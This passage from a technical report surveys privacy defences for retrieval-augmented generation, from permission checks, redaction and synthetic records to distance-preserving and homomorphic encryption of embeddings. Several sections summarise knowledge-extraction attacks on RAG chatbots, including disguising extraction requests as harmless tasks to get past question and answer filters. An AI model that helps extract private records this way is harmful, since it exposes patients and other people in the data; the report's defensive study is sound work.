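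Checking permissions before the search avoids the shortage because the system compares the question only with permitted vectors. It can score every permitted vector if there are few, but it needs an index if there are many. Deleting forbidden vectors from an HNSW graph can cut the links that lead to permitted ones. The search can instead pass through forbidden vectors without returning them, but this takes longer. An owner with a few separate departments can build an index for each, though this is wasteful when the same note belongs in several.

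In either case, the check has to happen before the passages reach the model. Instructing the model to withhold certain things from certain users isn't a permission check, because it relies on the model obeying the owner rather than the user. The copying experiments show that this is unreliable.

If the server can decrypt every note, a bug or a dishonest administrator can also get around the filter's list of permitted readers. SecureRAG builds the permissions into the encryption with attribute-based encryption. In its usual form, the owner encrypts each passage under a rule such as "doctor AND cardiology", and a trusted authority gives each user a key that encodes their attributes. The key opens a passage only if those attributes satisfy the rule. Users can't pool their keys, so a dermatologist and a cardiology clerk can't together read a note meant for cardiologists.

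This stops the server from giving a readable note to the wrong person. The vectors need separate protection, and the model still receives the passage in plain text after an authorised user decrypts it. Revoking access is also awkward, because a doctor who leaves cardiology still has a working key until it expires or the owner encrypts the notes again.

Good permissions limit an extraction attack to documents the user could already open. In the experiments above, one account could reach the whole collection. If an account can reach only 5% of it, even a perfect attack yields only that 5%. An employee could still copy thousands of permitted files before leaving for a competitor, but that problem predates language models.

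Permissions don't help when users have no right to read any of the records, because a strict filter would leave the chatbot with no records to retrieve. The medical dialogues in these experiments represent such a case, in which a public chatbot answers from earlier patients' cases.

### Removing names and other identifiers

The owner of that chatbot could alter the records instead. The simplest way is to have software find names, phone numbers and addresses, then mask them or replace them with pseudonyms. This works best on details with a fixed format, such as email addresses.

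Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*, argue that redaction misses a lot of what identifies people. Their example is a person who writes that they have just returned from the oncology department of a particular hospital and that chemotherapy is going well. The text contains no name for a detector to find, but a neighbour or colleague might know who wrote it.

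Even for the identifiers that software can recognise, small error rates add up. Suppose a detector catches 99% of them and each note contains 20. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 in a note is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. In a collection of 100,000 notes, roughly 18,000 would still contain at least one identifier.

Redacting more makes the text less useful. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that deleting every named entity leaves almost no useful information. Deleting names also makes search less useful. If a doctor asks whether Mrs Alvarez has bled while on warfarin and every name in the index is blank, the search can find notes about bleeding and warfarin but can't identify which are hers. Removing the dates could make it impossible to say whether she bled before or after she started the drug.

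Consistent pseudonyms solve part of this. If Mrs Alvarez is always "Patient 4471", software can replace her name in a question with the pseudonym and find the right notes. Someone then has to protect the table that links names to pseudonyms. Her notes also stay linked to each other, so a user who identifies her from one unusual detail gets the rest of her history. Whichever method the owner chooses, they have to apply it before embedding the text, because anyone who inverts vectors made from the original text can recover the names.

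### Replacing the records with synthetic ones

Zeng and colleagues propose going further by giving the model an artificial stand-in for each record. Their method, SAGE, uses language models to write the stand-ins in advance. One model identifies the important attributes, such as a patient's symptoms, from a few examples. For each record, another model extracts the details for those attributes, and a third writes a new record from them. In a second stage, a checking model compares the new record with the original and lists any privacy problems, and a rewriting model fixes them. This stage repeats until the checking model labels the result safe.

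The table shows what happened when an attacker sent 250 questions about particular diseases to a system that used GPT-3.5 and medical dialogues. An answer counts as copied if it repeats at least 10 tokens from the original records.

| What the model reads | Answers with copied text | Targeted dialogues extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 132 | 75 |
| Simple paraphrases | 81 | 42 |
| SAGE, first stage only | 36 | 12 |
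| SAGE, both stages | 0 | 0 |

A similar test mixed personal details from Enron emails into Wikipedia text. With the full method, 7 of 250 answers still contained copied text, but none contained any of the personal details the attacker wanted.

The zeros don't rule out leaks, because the test counts only copied words. A stand-in that described a 58-year-old bus driver with HIV in new wording would pass. SAGE has no formal guarantee. Its first stage is meant to preserve the key facts of each record, and the only safeguard against preserving too many is a language model's check that the result is safe.

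It's also unclear how well the synthetic records replace the originals. Zeng and colleagues compared generated medical answers with real doctors' replies, using ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.077 with no records, 0.079 with the originals and 0.094 with SAGE's synthetic records. Because the originals barely improved the score, this test can't show whether the synthetic records kept what made them useful. On four sets of general-knowledge questions, SAGE scored slightly above the original text on two and below it on the other two.

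Altered details may be acceptable in a public chatbot that needs typical cases, but not for a doctor asking about one patient, because the record might give the wrong dose or date. SAGE also leaves the original index in place. The system searches for the original record and swaps in its stand-in afterwards, so a host that holds the vectors can still try to invert them.

### Filtering and rationing the answers

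Other defences leave the records unchanged and try to catch the attack. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against six attacks: blocking suspicious questions, ignoring passages that aren't similar enough to the question, instructing the model not to reveal private text, and making it summarise.

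Blocking suspicious questions stopped most of the attacks that openly asked for copies, but not the one that used natural questions. The similarity threshold gave the strongest protection overall, because artificial attack questions usually don't closely resemble any real document. With the threshold, the share of fetched results that were new passages fell from 60.9% to 24.0% for the attack that had explored the collections best, but rose from 24.5% to 31.3% for the natural-question attack. A threshold also discards weak results, so this share can rise even when the number of new passages falls. A stricter threshold brought nearly every attack close to zero, but also made the search miss many passages that honest users needed.

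In *The Good and The Bad*, summarising the retrieved text cut the success of untargeted copying by about half, but it slightly increased the number of personal details that leaked when the attacker targeted them in the Enron emails. A summary keeps whatever is relevant to the question, and the attacker had asked for those details.

Filters on both questions and answers do better, at least against attacks that don't expect them. In one *LeakDojo* test, a question filter alone cut five of the six attacks to below 1% leakage. When the researchers disguised the requests as harmless tasks, much of the leakage came back. Adding an answer filter, which blocked replies that overlapped too much with the retrieved text, roughly halved that leakage in most cases. Coşğun and colleagues attacked systems that moderated both questions and answers, and recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents on the targets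 where their attack worked best.

Limiting the number of questions is cruder, but it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If each question fetches $k$ passages, $B$ questions can expose at most $kB$ passages. With ten passages per question and 20 questions a day, one account can reach at most 73,000 passages in a year, or 7.3% of a collection of a million.

Small collections get much less protection. On 1,000 medical dialogues, Yao and colleagues' attack reached half of the documents after 209 questions, 70% after 568 and 90% after 2,434. At 20 questions a day, that would take about 10 days, a month and four months, or a tenth of the time with ten accounts. Fetching fewer passages per question also helps. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, 1,000 questions reached about 28% of the documents at $k = 5$ and more than 60% at $k = 20$.

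A quota can slow down someone trying to extract the whole collection, but it does little to protect an individual patient. Membership inference takes about 30 questions, less than two days' allowance, and someone asking about one named person may need only one good answer.

### What a permitted user can still work out

If permissions keep the model from receiving notes that the user may not read, no question can get it to repeat them. Protecting individuals is harder when the user is allowed to have the answers but not to learn about the people behind them.

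Suppose a hospital lets its researchers ask for summaries of notes they aren't allowed to open. On Monday, a researcher asks how many patients on a ward have HIV, and the answer is 11. One new patient arrives that evening and nobody leaves. On Tuesday the answer is 12. The researcher was entitled to both answers, but together they reveal the new patient's diagnosis.

None of the defences above reliably prevents this. Neither answer contains a name to redact or a passage that an output filter could match, and two questions won't exhaust any reasonable quota. Yao and colleagues suggest analysing a user's whole sequence of questions, but they didn't test this, and here the sequence is only the same sensible question asked twice. A firm limit on this kind of inference requires differential privacy.

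## Can a server search vectors that are scrambled but keep their distances?

Finding the nearest passages requires only the distances between vectors, and applying the same rotation to every vector preserves those distances. A hospital could therefore use one secret key to rotate the embeddings of its notes and of each question, and the same notes would stay nearest. The scrambled vectors are still ordinary lists of numbers, so the host can search them with a standard HNSW index, and comparing two of them is as fast as before.

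At least one company, IronCore Labs, already sells a product that does this. Its *How It Works* describes Cloaked AI, which roughly preserves the distances between vectors so that customers can search and cluster their encrypted embeddings. The company acknowledges that this gives up some security for usability. The drawback is that the host can cluster the encrypted vectors too.

### An exact scheme that failed

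Asymmetric scalar-product-preserving encryption (ASPE), which dates from 2009, preserves relevance scores exactly. In its simplest form, the owner picks a secret invertible matrix $M$ and adds one number to each record $p$ and each question $q$:

$$\hat p = \left(p,\ -\tfrac12\lVert p\rVert^2\right), \qquad \hat q = r\,(q,\ 1)$$

Here $r$ is a positive random number, new for each question. The host stores $M^\top \hat p$ and receives $M^{-1}\hat q$. When it multiplies them, the matrices cancel:

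$$(M^\top \hat p)^\top (M^{-1}\hat q) = \hat p^\top \hat q = r\left(p^\top q - \tfrac12\lVert p\rVert^2\right)$$

The squared distance between $p$ and $q$ is $\lVert p\rVert^2 - 2p^\top q + \lVert q\rVert^2$, so the record with the highest score is also the nearest. The matrices don't cancel between two records, so the host can't measure their distance directly. A stronger version also pads the vectors with dummy numbers and splits them according to a secret string of bits. Its inventors claimed it would withstand an attacker who knew some records and their encrypted forms.

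Asymmetric scalar-product-preserving encryption isn't secure against a host that knows enough of the records, because every exact score gives the host a linear equation in the hidden numbers, and enough equations have only one solution. *Secure Nearest Neighbor Revisited* (Yao, Li and Xiao, 2013) described an attack that used known questions to solve for the records without finding the key. *Revisiting Security Risks of Asymmetric Scalar Product Preserving Encryption and Its Variants* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that this attack failed as described because it ignored the unknown multiplier $r$ in each question, and presented one that worked. For vectors of $d$ numbers, the new attack needs $d+1$ known records (769 for a 768-number embedding) and the encrypted questions that the host receives anyway, and it recovers the whole database and every question. In the paper's example,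 a host could come to know a record by hearing that someone has joined a club and seeing one new encrypted record appear.

Later variants disguised the scores. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a linear, exponential or logarithmic disguise raises the number of known records an attacker needs only to $d+2$. Squaring the scores raises it to $0.5d^2 + 2.5d + 3$, or about 297,000 for vectors of 768 numbers. That many records are much harder to collect, but the scheme still fails once an attacker has them.

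Yao and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if the host has to find the exact nearest neighbour from the encrypted question and records alone, the problem is at least as hard as order-preserving encryption. Earlier work had shown that order-preserving encryption can't meet the standard definitions of security, so a designer has to either accept weaker security or relax the requirements on the search.

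### Adding noise to the distances

Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, relaxed exactness. Fast indexes already miss some neighbours, so a little more error may be acceptable. Their scheme, distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE), multiplies each vector by a secret number $s$ and adds a random vector $\lambda_p$:

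$$c_p = s\,p + \lambda_p, \qquad \lVert \lambda_p \rVert \le \frac{s\beta}{4}$$

The noise is new for every vector and equally likely to point in any direction, and the parameter $\beta$ sets its maximum length. Questions go through the same procedure. An encrypted distance involves two noise vectors, so it can differ from $s$ times the true distance by at most $s\beta/2$. If record $a$ is closer to the question than record $b$ by more than $\beta$, then

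$$\lVert c_q - c_a\rVert \le s\lVert q-a\rVert + \frac{s\beta}{2} < s\lVert q-b\rVert - \frac{s\beta}{2} \le \lVert c_q - c_b\rVert$$

and $a$ still comes first. If the gap is smaller than $\beta$, the order may flip.

The four invented passages about warfarin from the start of the report show both outcomes. With $s = 10$ and $\beta = 0.2$, no noise vector is longer than 0.5. The question at (0.6, 0.8) scales to (6, 8), and noise of (−0.3, 0.3) moves it to (5.7, 8.3).

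| Passage | True distance | Scaled vector | Noise | Encrypted vector | Encrypted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nosebleed, taking warfarin | 0.28 | (8, 6) | (0.3, −0.3) | (8.3, 5.7) | 3.68 |
| Warfarin started | 0.36 | (2.8, 9.6) | (0.3, −0.2) | (3.1, 9.4) | 2.82 |
| Gums bled | 0.63 | (9.6, 2.8) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (9.4, 3.2) | 6.30 |
| Physiotherapy | 1.41 | (8, −6) | (0.1, 0.4) | (8.1, −5.6) | 14.11 |

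The two warfarin notes differ by only 0.08 in their distance from the question, and here the noise reverses their order. Both are closer to the question than the dental note by more than 0.2, so no noise within the limit could put the dental note ahead of them. A search for the top two notes would still return the right ones, but a search for only the top one would return the wrong note.

A larger $\beta$ hides the vectors better but causes more of these swaps. If the embeddings all have length 1, the encrypted vectors all have a length close to the secret factor $s$, so $s$ hides very little and nearly all of the protection comes from the noise.

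Fuchsbauer and colleagues proved that the scheme prevents one form of membership inference. They also proved that it resists attacks that match encrypted values to common plaintext ones, provided the vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution. A hospital can't assume its vectors meet that condition, because notes about the same patient are not independent.

### Getting the accuracy back

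Liu and colleagues combine the noisy vectors with a slower, exact method. The owner encrypts each record in two ways and builds an HNSW index on the noisy version. The host searches this index for more candidates than the user needs, then picks the best of them using the other version. That version uses distance comparison encryption, which shows which of two records is closer to the question and is meant to reveal nothing else, including the distances themselves.

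One of these exact comparisons takes $4d + 32$ basic arithmetic steps, or 3,104 for a 768-number embedding, while an earlier exact scheme needs about 38 million. The exact form also takes about eight times the space of the original vectors. On four collections of about a million vectors each, the complete search took three to seven times as much computation as an unprotected HNSW search at a recall@10 of 90%. Three of the collections held image features and the other held word vectors, so the tests didn't cover embeddings of whole passages.

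Liu and colleagues chose $\beta$ so that the noisy index alone would find at most about half of the true nearest neighbours. They reason that an attacker then has only a 50% chance of identifying a true neighbour. That may be true of the links in the stored index, but not of users' questions, because the host itself makes the exact comparisons that correct the index's errors. At 90% recall, the host has identified nine of the ten records nearest to the question.

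### Protecting the distances between records

To answer a question, the host needs to compare it with the records, but not the records with each other. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, try to preserve only the distances that search needs. Their scheme, CAPRISE, is a version of DCPE that divides the noise unequally, with at most $3s\beta/8$ for a record and $s\beta/8$ for a question. These limits still add up to $s\beta/2$, so the guarantee for distances between a question and a record is unchanged. The noise in two records can add up to $3s\beta/4$, so the old guarantee no longer covers the distance between them.

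This blurs the distances between records but doesn't hide them. By the same reasoning, two distances still keep their order whenever they differ by more than $1.5\beta$. In one test, Ye and colleagues picked a stored vector at random and ranked the others by their distance from it. At every embedding size they tried, the ranking under CAPRISE matched the true one less closely than the ranking under ordinary DCPE did.

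CAPRISE is the core of a complete retrieval system called ppRAG, in which the user's device embeds and encrypts everything before uploading it. Encryption is fast, taking about 15 milliseconds for a batch of 128 texts that took about 80 milliseconds to embed. With 768-number embeddings, CAPRISE encrypted 2,339 vectors a second, compared with the 250 to 300 reported for RemoteRAG, an earlier system that uses homomorphic encryption. These figures don't include search time.

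The accuracy is harder to judge because Ye and colleagues claim it is high but give no recall or NDCG figure. They do report the extra work required by a further protection, which adds noise to the question before encrypting it. The user then has to fetch extra records, decrypt them and rank them again. To be sure of getting the ten best records out of 100,000, the user had to fetch 108 at the lower of two noise levels and 571 at the higher one. With embeddings twice as long, the numbers rose to 245 and 1,492.

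Ye and colleagues also ran vec2text, the attack that reconstructs text from unprotected embeddings, on vectors encrypted with $s = 3$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Its BLEU score fell from 83.0 to 12.4, although about half of the reconstructed words were still right. The noise was small, at most 0.075 long on a vector of length 1, or about 0.003 on each of 768 numbers. Morris and colleagues needed about three times as much noise to lower the score that far. Part of the drop under CAPRISE may therefore come from the threefold scaling, which an attacker can undo by dividing each vector by its length. Ye and colleagues don't say whether they did this, and they didn't train the attack on encrypted vectors.

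The value of $\beta$ may also be too low. Liu and colleagues give the recommended minimum for DCPE as the square root of the largest entry in any vector. For 768-number vectors of length 1, a $\beta$ of 0.2 meets this minimum only if no entry is above 0.04, which would require nearly all the entries to be about the same size. Ye and colleagues warn that $\beta$ must be calibrated separately for each collection and embedding model.

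### What the host can still see

*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, which builds on the scheme of Liu and colleagues, acknowledges that DCPE doesn't hide the distances between encrypted vectors or the approximate order they imply. The host can therefore look for clusters before anyone has asked a question. It can also often recognise a repeated question, because two encryptions of the same question are never more than $s\beta/2$ apart. In all of these systems, the host also knows which records it returned.

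Zhang and colleagues studied how much the returned records reveal on their own. Their attack, SAGE, shares its name with the unrelated method for writing synthetic records. It uses only the identifiers that come back together, without any vectors, distances or rankings. In the earlier example of seven medical records, the queries returned {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {2,3,4}, {5,6,7} and {4,5,6}. For each pair of records, SAGE divides the number of queries that returned both by the number that returned either. Records 5 and 6 always appear together, so they score 1. Records 1 and 2 share two queries out of three and score 0.67, while records 4 and 5 share one out of four and score 0.25. The scores split the records into two groups, 1 to 4 and 5 to 7.

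The groups do not yet have topic labels. In one version of the attack, the host knows the topics of a few records. If record 2 is about cardiology and record 6 is about dermatology, those labels spread along the strong links to the rest of each group. The last query returned one cardiology record and two dermatology records, so SAGE labels that query dermatology. In the other version, the host knows only how common each topic is, perhaps from published hospital statistics, and matches group sizes to those proportions.

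Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on four collections, with 2,000 queries that each returned 100 records. The table gives the percentage of records that each method labelled correctly. It also includes two simple baselines, one that labels every record with the most common topic and one that copies the label of the known record with the strongest link.

| Collection | Topics | Most common topic | SAGE, proportions only | Copy a known neighbour | SAGE, 1% of labels known |
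|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 45.1 | 66.9 | 79.8 | 84.3 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 57.1 | 64.9 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 21 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 27.5 | 27.8 |

Given 1% of the labels, SAGE identified the topics of nearly half the medical records and 52.5% of the medical queries. Copying a neighbour's label worked almost as well on every collection, with hardly any difference on the images. The access pattern itself leaks this information, and a simple attack can exploit it.

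The attack doesn't need much data either. With 100 queries, it labelled 80.0% of the news records and 32.8% of the medical ones correctly. With 0.1% of the labels and the full 2,000 queries, the figures were 81.6% and 35.7%. Each query returned far more records than most language models receive, though. Accuracy was lower when queries returned only a few records, and in some collections it levelled off or fell when they returned very many.

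Topic proportions alone are much less useful. On the medical questions and the images, this version did worse than labelling every record with the most common topic. Even on the news articles, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs. SAGE was worse at naming the groups than at finding them. With the best possible names, its groups would have labelled 31.6% of the medical records correctly instead of 7.3%, so a host that learned the names some other way could still use the groups.

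Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Quiver, an open-source vector database that supports DCPE. They raised the noise parameter $\beta$ in steps from 0.02 to 1.6. Recall@100 fell from about 99% to between 69% and 77%, so honest users lost up to 31% of their correct results. The attack with known labels stayed almost as accurate. At the highest setting, its accuracy was 84.2%, 64.7%, 46.9% and 27.1% on the four collections, within a percentage point of the results without encryption.

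Search still worked at $\beta = 1.6$, even though the guarantee then covers only gaps of more than 1.6 and two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. It worked because random noise in hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the line between any two vectors, so it lengthens all the distances by similar amounts and leaves most of their order intact. For the same reason, related records still come back together.

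Periodically giving the records new identifiers would help if the host couldn't link them to the old ones. In an idealised test that changed the identifiers after every 50 to 500 queries, the proportions-only version fell below the most-common-topic baseline on the news articles and Yahoo Answers. The other version kept much of its accuracy if the host could recognise its known records after each change. In a DCPE system, new identifiers would do little by themselves, because the host could recognise each record by its unchanged encrypted vector. To prevent this, the system needs storage that hides access patterns, which a later section covers.

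### Learning the scrambling from matched pairs

SAGE doesn't recover the vectors, but an attacker who has some original embeddings and their scrambled forms can, even when there is noise. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested this on systems that use scrambling for access control. In these systems, each group of readers gets its own secret transformation. A trusted server applies it to the group's documents and questions, and an untrusted database stores the results. A cardiologist's question then lands near the cardiology notes and far from other groups' notes.

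This works well as a filter. With nine groups and no protection, every question returned at least one document the user wasn't allowed to see, and about 86% of results were forbidden. With the transformations, no results were forbidden, and search quality hardly suffered.

The transformations were also easy to learn. Nouyep and colleagues tested two access-control schemes, a combination of the two, and DCPE as implemented by IronCore Labs. For every scheme, an attack needed between 200 and 400 matched pairs to succeed, meaning that the vectors it recovered reproduced at least 80% of the correct top ten results. The table gives the DCPE results, including the number of pairs needed to forge a question that the database would treat as coming from the target group.

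| Numbers in each embedding | Pairs to recover embeddings | Pairs to forge questions |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 300 | 500 |
| 768 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1,024 | 400 | 1,200 |

The attacker can recover 768-number embeddings from only 300 pairs because the embeddings don't use all their dimensions equally. In the 768-number model, 182 directions account for 90% of the variation. The noise in DCPE limited the accuracy of the recovered vectors, and the overlap in results levelled off at about 90%. But the attack needed at most 100 more pairs against DCPE than against the access-control scheme that adds no noise. An attacker who recovers the embeddings can then try to turn them back into text.

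These attacks assume a lot of access. The attacker is a user from another group who colludes with the cloud provider to get the matched pairs, and a forged question also has to reach the database without passing through the trusted server. Nouyep and colleagues are testing what protection remains once pairs have leaked, and they don't claim that a host would normally have them. They suggest changing the keys regularly, to limit the pairs available for any one transformation, and authenticating each question before it reaches the database.

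Neither measure stops the host from seeing which documents belong together. Nouyep and colleagues sorted the documents into their nine groups almost perfectly, even under DCPE, using only the scrambled vectors and no key or matched pairs. The same clustering failed completely on the unprotected embeddings, because documents from different groups were mixed together. Giving each group a separate key kept its documents out of other users' results but made the groups visible to the host.

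## Can a server rank vectors that stay fully encrypted?

Distance-preserving encryption lets a host compare vectors quickly, but it also lets the host group them by topic. Homomorphic encryption hides the distances too. The host computes on encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted score, which only the holder of the secret key can read. The encryption is randomised, so two encryptions of the same question look unrelated. But because the host can't read the scores, it can't tell which one is highest.

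### One encrypted inner product

Suppose a question has the vector (3, −1, 2) and the host holds a readable record with the vector (2, 4, 1). The client encrypts each number of the question and sends the results, called ciphertexts. Write $E(3)$ for an encryption of 3. The host can combine $E(a)$ and $E(b)$ into $E(a+b)$ without the key. It can therefore also multiply a ciphertext by a number that it can read, because 2 × 3 is just 3 + 3:

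$$2\,E(3) + 4\,E(-1) + 1\,E(2) = E(6) + E(-4) + E(2) = E(4)$$

The client decrypts the result and gets 4, the inner product. The host sees neither the question nor the score. *Encrypted Vector Similarity Computations Using Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) applies this addition-only method to face recognition, but encrypts the stored vectors and leaves the new one, from a phone's camera, readable. It scales every vector to length 1 beforehand because it can't compute cosine similarity directly under this kind of encryption.

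Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply two ciphertexts. Saeki, Kawahara and Aman (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets*, distinguish BFV, which works on whole numbers, from CKKS, which works on real numbers. With BFV, the owner has to round the embeddings to whole numbers first, but the arithmetic is then exact. CKKS accepts the embeddings as they are, but its results have a small error.

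CKKS packs thousands of numbers into the "slots" of one ciphertext and adds or multiplies all the slots at once. Multiplying two vectors this way leaves each product in its own slot, so the host sums them by repeatedly rotating the slots and adding the rotated copy to the original. In the example, padded to four slots, the products are (6, −4, 2, 0). Rotating by two places and adding gives (8, −4, 8, −4). Rotating that by one place and adding gives (4, 4, 4, 4), with the answer in every slot. A vector of 768 numbers, padded to 1,024, needs ten rotations. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (Kurilenko, 2026) reports scoring 100 readable vectors of 672 numbers in about 0.22 seconds with a similar packed layout.

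### When the records are encrypted too

A hospital can't leave its notes' vectors readable on the host, so it has to encrypt both numbers in each product. The host then multiplies $E(3)$ by $E(2)$ instead of by a plain 2. According to *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024), these products, along with rotations, take the most computation of any CKKS operations.

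They also make the noise grow. Every ciphertext contains a small random error, which the encryption needs in order to be secure. Adding two ciphertexts adds their errors, but multiplying them also multiplies each error by the other number:

$$(a + e_1)(b + e_2) = ab + a\,e_2 + b\,e_1 + e_1 e_2$$

With $a = 3$, $b = 2$ and errors of 0.001, the product is about 6.005, so one multiplication makes the error five times as large. After each multiplication, CKKS rescales the result to keep the numbers manageable, and each rescaling uses up part of a fixed allowance. The client therefore has to decide in advance how many multiplications in a row the host may do, which is called the depth. Multiplying eight numbers together takes seven multiplications but a depth of only three, because the host can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs until one number is left. When the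 allowance runs out, the host needs a slow refreshing step, called bootstrapping, before it can multiply again.

More depth means larger ciphertexts. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim calculate in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) that at a depth of four, which is enough for scoring, an encrypted vector of 128 numbers takes 51 KB, compared with 512 bytes unencrypted. A million such vectors would grow from about 0.5 GB to 51 GB. If the host also had to test each score against a threshold, it would need a depth of about 11 and 2.4 times as much space.

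### Why ranking costs more than scoring

To compare two scores, the host needs a function that jumps from one value to another as their difference passes zero. Additions and multiplications produce only polynomials, which are smooth and can't jump. The host can get close by applying a suitable polynomial again and again. Mazzone and colleagues give this one, from earlier work:

$$f(x) = \frac{35x - 35x^3 + 21x^5 - 5x^7}{16}$$

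It pushes positive differences towards 1 and negative ones towards −1. The speed depends heavily on how far apart the scores are:

| Times applied | Difference of 0.4 | Difference of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Each application of the polynomial uses a depth of about three. Two scores that differ by 0.4 need a depth of about six, and two that differ by 0.004 need about 24. Mazzone and colleagues add a second, steeper polynomial that shortens the process, but close scores still need the most depth, and the top results of a search often have close scores.

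To rank a list, the host also has to compare every pair of scores, because a score's rank, counting up from the lowest, is one more than the number of scores below it. Mazzone and colleagues copy the scores into the rows of one grid and the columns of another, which lets a single packed comparison cover all the pairs. Their method ranked 128 values in 5.76 seconds, found the largest or smallest in 12.83 seconds and sorted the list in 78.64 seconds. An earlier method needed about five minutes to find the largest. But 128 values already make 16,384 pairs, and longer lists have to be split over several ciphertexts. On a single thread, finding the smallest value took 32 seconds for a list of 128 and 1,994 seconds for a list of 1,024.

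The host can avoid ranking by returning every document whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, which takes one comparison per document. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *GoldenRetriever*, tested this on sets of 100 documents that the host could read, with only the question encrypted:

| Method | Time per question |
|---|---|
| No encryption | 3.7 s |
| Encrypted threshold test | 1,052 s |
| Encrypted ranking | 16,580 s |

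These times include returning the documents as well as selecting them. To hide which documents matched, the host multiplies every document's text, stored as numbers, by an encrypted 1 or 0 and returns the whole set, with zeros in place of the documents that failed. Scoring and the threshold test took only about 475 of the 1,052 seconds. Gao and colleagues also used slower processors than Mazzone and colleagues and no graphics card, so the 16,580 seconds doesn't reflect ranking alone.

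With a threshold of 0.5, the threshold method separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones perfectly, but the test was easy because each set held two relevant documents and 98 taken from other questions. At 0.7, the method missed half of the relevant documents. In a hospital's collection, where hundreds of notes may mention warfarin, a fixed threshold could return far too many passages for one question and none for another.

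The other option is to send the encrypted scores to someone with the key. In Isozaki and colleagues' system, the host first scores the question against about 1,000 cluster centres. The client decrypts those scores and picks 16 clusters. The host scores about 18,000 smaller clusters inside them, the client picks 32 or 64 of those, and the host scores the records they contain. The client then decrypts the final scores and ranks the records.

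On 1.39 billion image vectors, this put the nearest image in the top ten 90% of the time and took 6.1 seconds per question on one graphics card. That time excludes network transfer and the client's decryption. It also assumes that the host already stores the vectors encrypted, which would take about 142 TB at this setting. In the experiments, the host instead kept an unencrypted database and encrypted vectors as needed.

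### When small errors change the order

Even when the client does the ranking, the decrypted scores contain errors. Suppose two passages have true scores of 0.812 and 0.808. If encryption changes the first by −0.003 and the second by +0.003, the client sees 0.809 and 0.811 and ranks them in the wrong order.

This can't happen if each error is smaller than half the gap between the true scores. Write $s_a$ for the higher score, $s_b$ for the lower and $\delta$ for the gap. If both errors are below $\delta/2$ in size, then

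$$(s_a + e_a) - (s_b + e_b) = \delta + e_a - e_b > \delta - \frac{\delta}{2} - \frac{\delta}{2} = 0$$

In the example, the errors of 0.003 exceed half the gap, which is 0.002. The inequality shows that noise cannot reverse the order of two scores when each error is below half the gap. Li and colleagues, whose system PRAG is the main example below, wrongly write that it can.

Their security argument has a related problem. It treats the order of two scores as random to the server whenever they differ by less than twice the largest possible error, but typical errors may be far smaller than that. If errors can reach 0.003 but are usually near 0.0001, two scores that differ by 0.005 will almost always keep their order, so the server can infer the true order from which one the search preferred.

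Scoring encrypted vectors adds only small errors. Isozaki and colleagues found that their encrypted scores matched the unencrypted ones to about 0.0001, so scores more than about 0.0002 apart would stay in order. Approximate comparisons are a bigger risk to the ranking because a polynomial of limited depth can't reliably separate close scores.

### How PRAG searches an encrypted collection

PRAG lets a cloud server search encrypted vectors for a language model. In its PRAG-I mode, the server works alone and replaces comparisons with polynomials. In PRAG-II mode, the server sends encrypted distances to the client, which decrypts them and sends back its choice.

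The client first embeds the documents, encrypts the vectors with CKKS and uploads them, each with an ID. The server then sorts them into clusters using k-means, a method that assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. Because a PRAG-I server can't determine which centre is nearest, it computes an encrypted weight for each pair of vector and centre, with larger weights for closer pairs, and makes each new centre a weighted average. It uses a polynomial to approximate the division in that average. In PRAG-II, the client decrypts the distances and returns the number of the nearest centre.

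Within each cluster, the server builds an HNSW graph by inserting the vectors one at a time and linking each to close neighbours. When the search moves down a layer, PRAG-I again avoids a choice by continuing from a weighted blend of several candidates instead of one stored record. In PRAG-II, the client makes the choice at every layer.

In PRAG-I, the client compares the question with decrypted copies of the cluster centres and picks a few clusters. A client-side language model rewrites the question into several narrower ones for each cluster, and the client encrypts their vectors. The server searches the chosen clusters' graphs and returns candidates, which the client merges and ranks. In PRAG-II, the client also decrypts distances during the graph search and chooses where the server searches next.

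Li and colleagues leave unclear how the server in PRAG-I follows links through a graph. The server has to identify the record it has reached before it can follow that record's links, and an encrypted blend of several records doesn't identify one. But if the server could identify the next record, that would reveal to it which neighbour was closest.

They tested both modes on 100,000 samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, and compared them with four other encrypted search systems: SESR, FSkNN, MSecKNN and PDQ. Each search returned ten results.

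| System | Set-up | Time per search | Traffic per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAG-I | 398 s | 1.29 s | 4.1 MB |
| PRAG-II | 289 s | 7.91 s | 78.5 MB |
| SESR | 986 s | 166 s | 8.3 MB |
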